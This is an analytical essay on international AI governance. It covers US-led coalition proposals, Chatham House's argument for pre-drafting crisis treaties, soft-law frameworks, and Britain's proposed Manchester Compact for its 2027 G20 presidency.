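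In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A source told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the coalition to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the offer only if governments and civil society also help write the standards and the standards are enforceable.

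Trager and colleagues would open their club to any country that met its standards. A club that excludes China by name gives China no reason to meet the standards, and China has begun to organise its own club. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg reported. A country that disliked one club's rules could then join the other.

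### Preparing for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, doubt that either of these routes can achieve much under present conditions. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging.

In their account of the deadlock, the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Other countries mostly want access to the technology and fear that strict rules would cost them investment. International institutions have little power to enforce rules, and those that work by consensus tend to settle for what the least willing member will accept.

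Governments also have much less money and knowledge than the companies they would regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest data centre operators would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Finally, governments increasingly disagree about basic facts and which experts to believe, and better summits would not solve any of these problems.

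A crisis might turn voluntary cooperation into binding rules, because it shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. Wilkinson and colleagues think four things determine whether lasting rules follow: whether people see the event as a shared threat, whether someone has recognized authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests stay aligned afterwards. They apply these conditions to three cases.

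The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is an example of successful international cooperation. The crisis hit all the major economies at once, and officials understood fairly well how bank failures spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the financial system, and regulators agreed on stricter Basel banking standards. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

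In the second case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded ransoms. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name, while companies and Britain's new cyber security centre shared information informally. Britain reformed its own arrangements, but very little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure.

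International cooperation failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments mostly improvised separately, even though the pandemic caused an estimated 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths. They argued about the virus's origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that governments should draft treaties in advance. The drafters would settle the scope, main duties and language, but divide the text into modules so that governments could adopt the parts that fitted the crisis. The treaties would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Agreed "red lines" would specify which events trigger emergency procedures. Safety institutes would need formal crisis roles, governments would need emergency powers with legal limits, and companies would build in ways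 to shut down their systems.

Their example of a text prepared in advance is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years. But hydrofluorocarbons are mainly a climate problem and do little harm to ozone, and no sudden disaster prompted the agreement. The example therefore supports drafting early more than waiting for a crisis.

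The Chernobyl accident is better evidence that voluntary guidelines can lead to binding rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, but they had achieved little by themselves. Within five months of the accident, negotiators used them as a basis for two binding treaties, one on reporting accidents and one on assistance.

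Other crises have produced much less binding law, even in the same field.

| Crisis | Binding agreements between states | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance within five months, and on reactor safety in 1994 | Closer international cooperation on safety |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | No global treaty | Financial Stability Board and stricter Basel standards |
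| Fukushima, 2011 | None, after a proposed treaty amendment failed | A declaration on reactor safety in 2015 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | None | Reforms in Britain and clearer norms against attacking hospitals |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Revised health regulations in 2024 and a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, with many weak duties | Separate national reforms |

The response to the financial crisis, the study's main example of success, led to standards that national regulators enforced, not to a treaty. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding requirement to make reactors safer. The United States and others opposed it, even though the disaster was visible, the experts had authority, and the same agency was available as in 1986. So the four conditions may help but not be enough. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that climate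 change has also not led to commitments on the necessary scale.

The study understates what followed COVID-19, since governments did revise the International Health Regulations. But the revision took more than four years, and an AI agreement that took as long would arrive after several generations of new models.

An AI crisis might also make governments compete harder instead of cooperating. If a Chinese model caused a disaster, American leaders could conclude that they needed a larger lead. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was serious enough to alarm governments, but it mainly concerned American companies and has not led to a binding agreement. A worse accident could be too large to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues rightly call their approach second-best. Drafting treaties now takes few resources and would help even if the political opportunity came from an election or a change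 of leaders, but it would be reckless to postpone other safeguards in the hope that a disaster will lead to an agreement.

### Leaving most of the work to soft law

Much of what an AI regime has to do needs no treaty. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, describes a system with five parts. The system grew out of expert workshops held in 2023 by a standards body for engineers and the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute separate from the Carnegie Endowment.

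| Part of the system | Needs a treaty? |
|---|---|
| A neutral technical body that tracks which laws and standards win the widest acceptance | No |
| A body with limited powers to enforce global standards | Yes |
| Tools for certifying that an organisation meets the standards | No |
| Technology for auditing systems and reducing risks | No |
| A Global AI Observatory to inform governments about the science and fill gaps left by other institutions | No, though a treaty would help |

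Wallach and colleagues would prefer a treaty but do not think the other work can wait for one. States can try out commitments before formalising them, and a later treaty can build on existing institutions. Wallach and colleagues point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding when states adopted it in 1948. Governments agreed on two general treaties based on it only in 1966, and those treaties entered into force in 1976.

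The division of labour is sensible, and some of it is in place, since the UN's scientific panel now does part of the observatory's job. But the four soft components cannot settle the most important dispute, because only the fifth, which needs a treaty, could make an unwilling developer stop.

Timothy Meyer, an American legal scholar, gave a less hopeful reason why states choose soft law in *Soft Law as Delegation* (2009). States often doubt that today's rule will suit them later. Changing a treaty usually requires wide consent, but a powerful state can depart from a soft rule with few consequences, and others may follow until its new practice becomes the accepted one. By choosing soft law, states in effect let the most influential ones revise the rules. For example, Britain delayed its version of the latest Basel standards to see what the United States would do.

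Meyer's argument implies that the United States has reason to keep AI rules soft permanently, because it would have the most influence over how they change. Under soft rules, a weaker state gains faster rulemaking but loses the protection of a rule that its stronger partner cannot change alone.

One way to reach binding rules is for many governments to make overlapping ones, so that no single government controls them all. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued for this approach in climate policy because cities, states and countries could act without waiting for a global treaty and learn from one another's mistakes. Some overlapping rules already exist for AI, such as California's incident-reporting law and the European Union's AI Act. A developer that serves both markets may find it cheaper to follow the stricter rule everywhere. Local rules also bind companies even when no treaty connects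 those rules.

Overlapping rules reach only as far as each government's authority, so none of them could stop a training run in a country that wanted it to continue. A national government can also remove rules made by lower levels of government. Wilkinson and colleagues note that President Trump has tried to prevent American states from regulating AI. Overlapping rules would be most useful for producing tested clauses and experienced regulators for a later agreement between the main powers.

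### The Manchester Compact

Britain is about to test how far a voluntary process can go. At the UN in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up global principles and standards for AI, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reported. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the offer to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs what he wanted G20 members to agree to.

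*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact. All four are still aims, and each could become a soft or hard commitment.

| Guardrail | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Leaders endorse human control | A duty to pause a system that fails an agreed test |
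| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Companies promise to share more | A legal deadline for reporting defined incidents to other states |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Developers invite evaluators and set the terms | Evaluators have a legal right of access |
| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | A statement of values | Binding security rules for model weights |

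In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister called the principles the start of a conversation. He suggested that the independent experts might be embedded in the AI laboratories, which would be quite intrusive even without a treaty. He also read from a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though the institute stressed its uncertainty.

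Britain will first seek agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four principles, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a POLITICO article. The political compact would follow. Starting with standards is reasonable because officials and engineers can agree on how to run a test before leaders take up the harder question of what should happen to a model that fails it.

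The AI Security Institute is to publish details of the proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Britain takes over the group's presidency from the United States. The G20, which works by consensus, will then have only about eleven months to agree the compact before its leaders' summit in November 2027.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead this effort but needs the support of both the United States and China. In March, he and other Chatham House researchers described the deadlock, and the obstacles they listed remain. Before the G20's September meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). All the members, including Britain and China, then backed the American-led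 Carolina Principles (TechRepublic, 2026, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*).

Britain may be able to work around the American objection. Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, so independent checks would not require a new international body. He also pointedly used Trump's word "guardrails" when he spoke to MPs. China's likely objection to outside access is harder to avoid. China might accept common test methods applied by its own institute, but American officials would then have to trust the results.

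Enikos also uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", which suggests a fallback in which Britain could sign with whichever countries agreed. This group might include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and could grow into a club with real commercial power. Without the United States and China, though, it would not cover the countries where companies train most frontier models.

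Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 as prime minister in 2009 and persuaded rich countries to strengthen financial regulation. Brown could point to a crisis that was already hurting every member, while Burnham can point to warnings, a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and a few alarming incidents. A compact that kept the four guardrails, added exact reporting rules and was signed by both the United States and China would therefore be a considerable achievement, even without legal force.

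### Do soft steps lead to hard ones?

In other fields, voluntary rules have sometimes led to binding treaties, but not always. In the 1980s, UN bodies wrote voluntary guidelines under which exporters of dangerous pesticides and chemicals would first seek the importing country's consent. Governments ran the procedure for several years, learned that it worked, and in 1998 turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. In 1992, governments failed to agree on a forest treaty and adopted non-binding principles instead. They adopted another non-binding text in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty.

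The pesticide guidelines gave officials a specific procedure and a list of chemicals to apply it to, so a treaty mostly had to confirm what they were already doing. The forest principles began by affirming each state's right to use its own resources, and the countries with the largest forests were reluctant to go further. Present evidence suggests that the politics of AI resemble those of forests. The safety institutes' joint tests are closer to the pesticide procedure, but they have not yet created any obligations.

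Britain provides some evidence that soft cooperation can reduce the pressure for law. Its government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible because a country that legislates alone may lose investment without making foreign models safer. But if the compact takes until late 2027 and produces only principles, seeking it will have delayed a binding law by at least a year.

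Over the next two years, a few observations should help to tell the two possibilities apart.

| What to watch | Soft steps are building towards law | Soft steps are relieving the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The technical standards | Each draft has more exact tests and deadlines | Each draft has more exceptions and words like "appropriate" |
| The compact's last page | A date and mandate for negotiating binding rules | A promise to meet again |
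| Britain's AI bill | The government writes the standards into law | The government cites the compact as a reason to wait |
| Company behaviour | Developers accept costly checks they had previously refused | Developers publish what they were already doing |

A mandate with a deadline is worth looking for because one has worked before. In 1995 the parties to the climate convention agreed in Berlin to negotiate binding targets within two years, and did so at Kyoto. The British bill is probably the most informative of the four signs, because Burnham's government can introduce it without anyone else's consent. If it has not done so a year after leaders sign a compact, American or Chinese resistance will no longer explain the delay.

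Company behaviour is the hardest to interpret, because developers that sign early often already comply. Researchers would need to record what each company does before the compact, then compare companies that sign with those that do not. The AI Security Institute could start collecting that information now, while the standards are still in draft.
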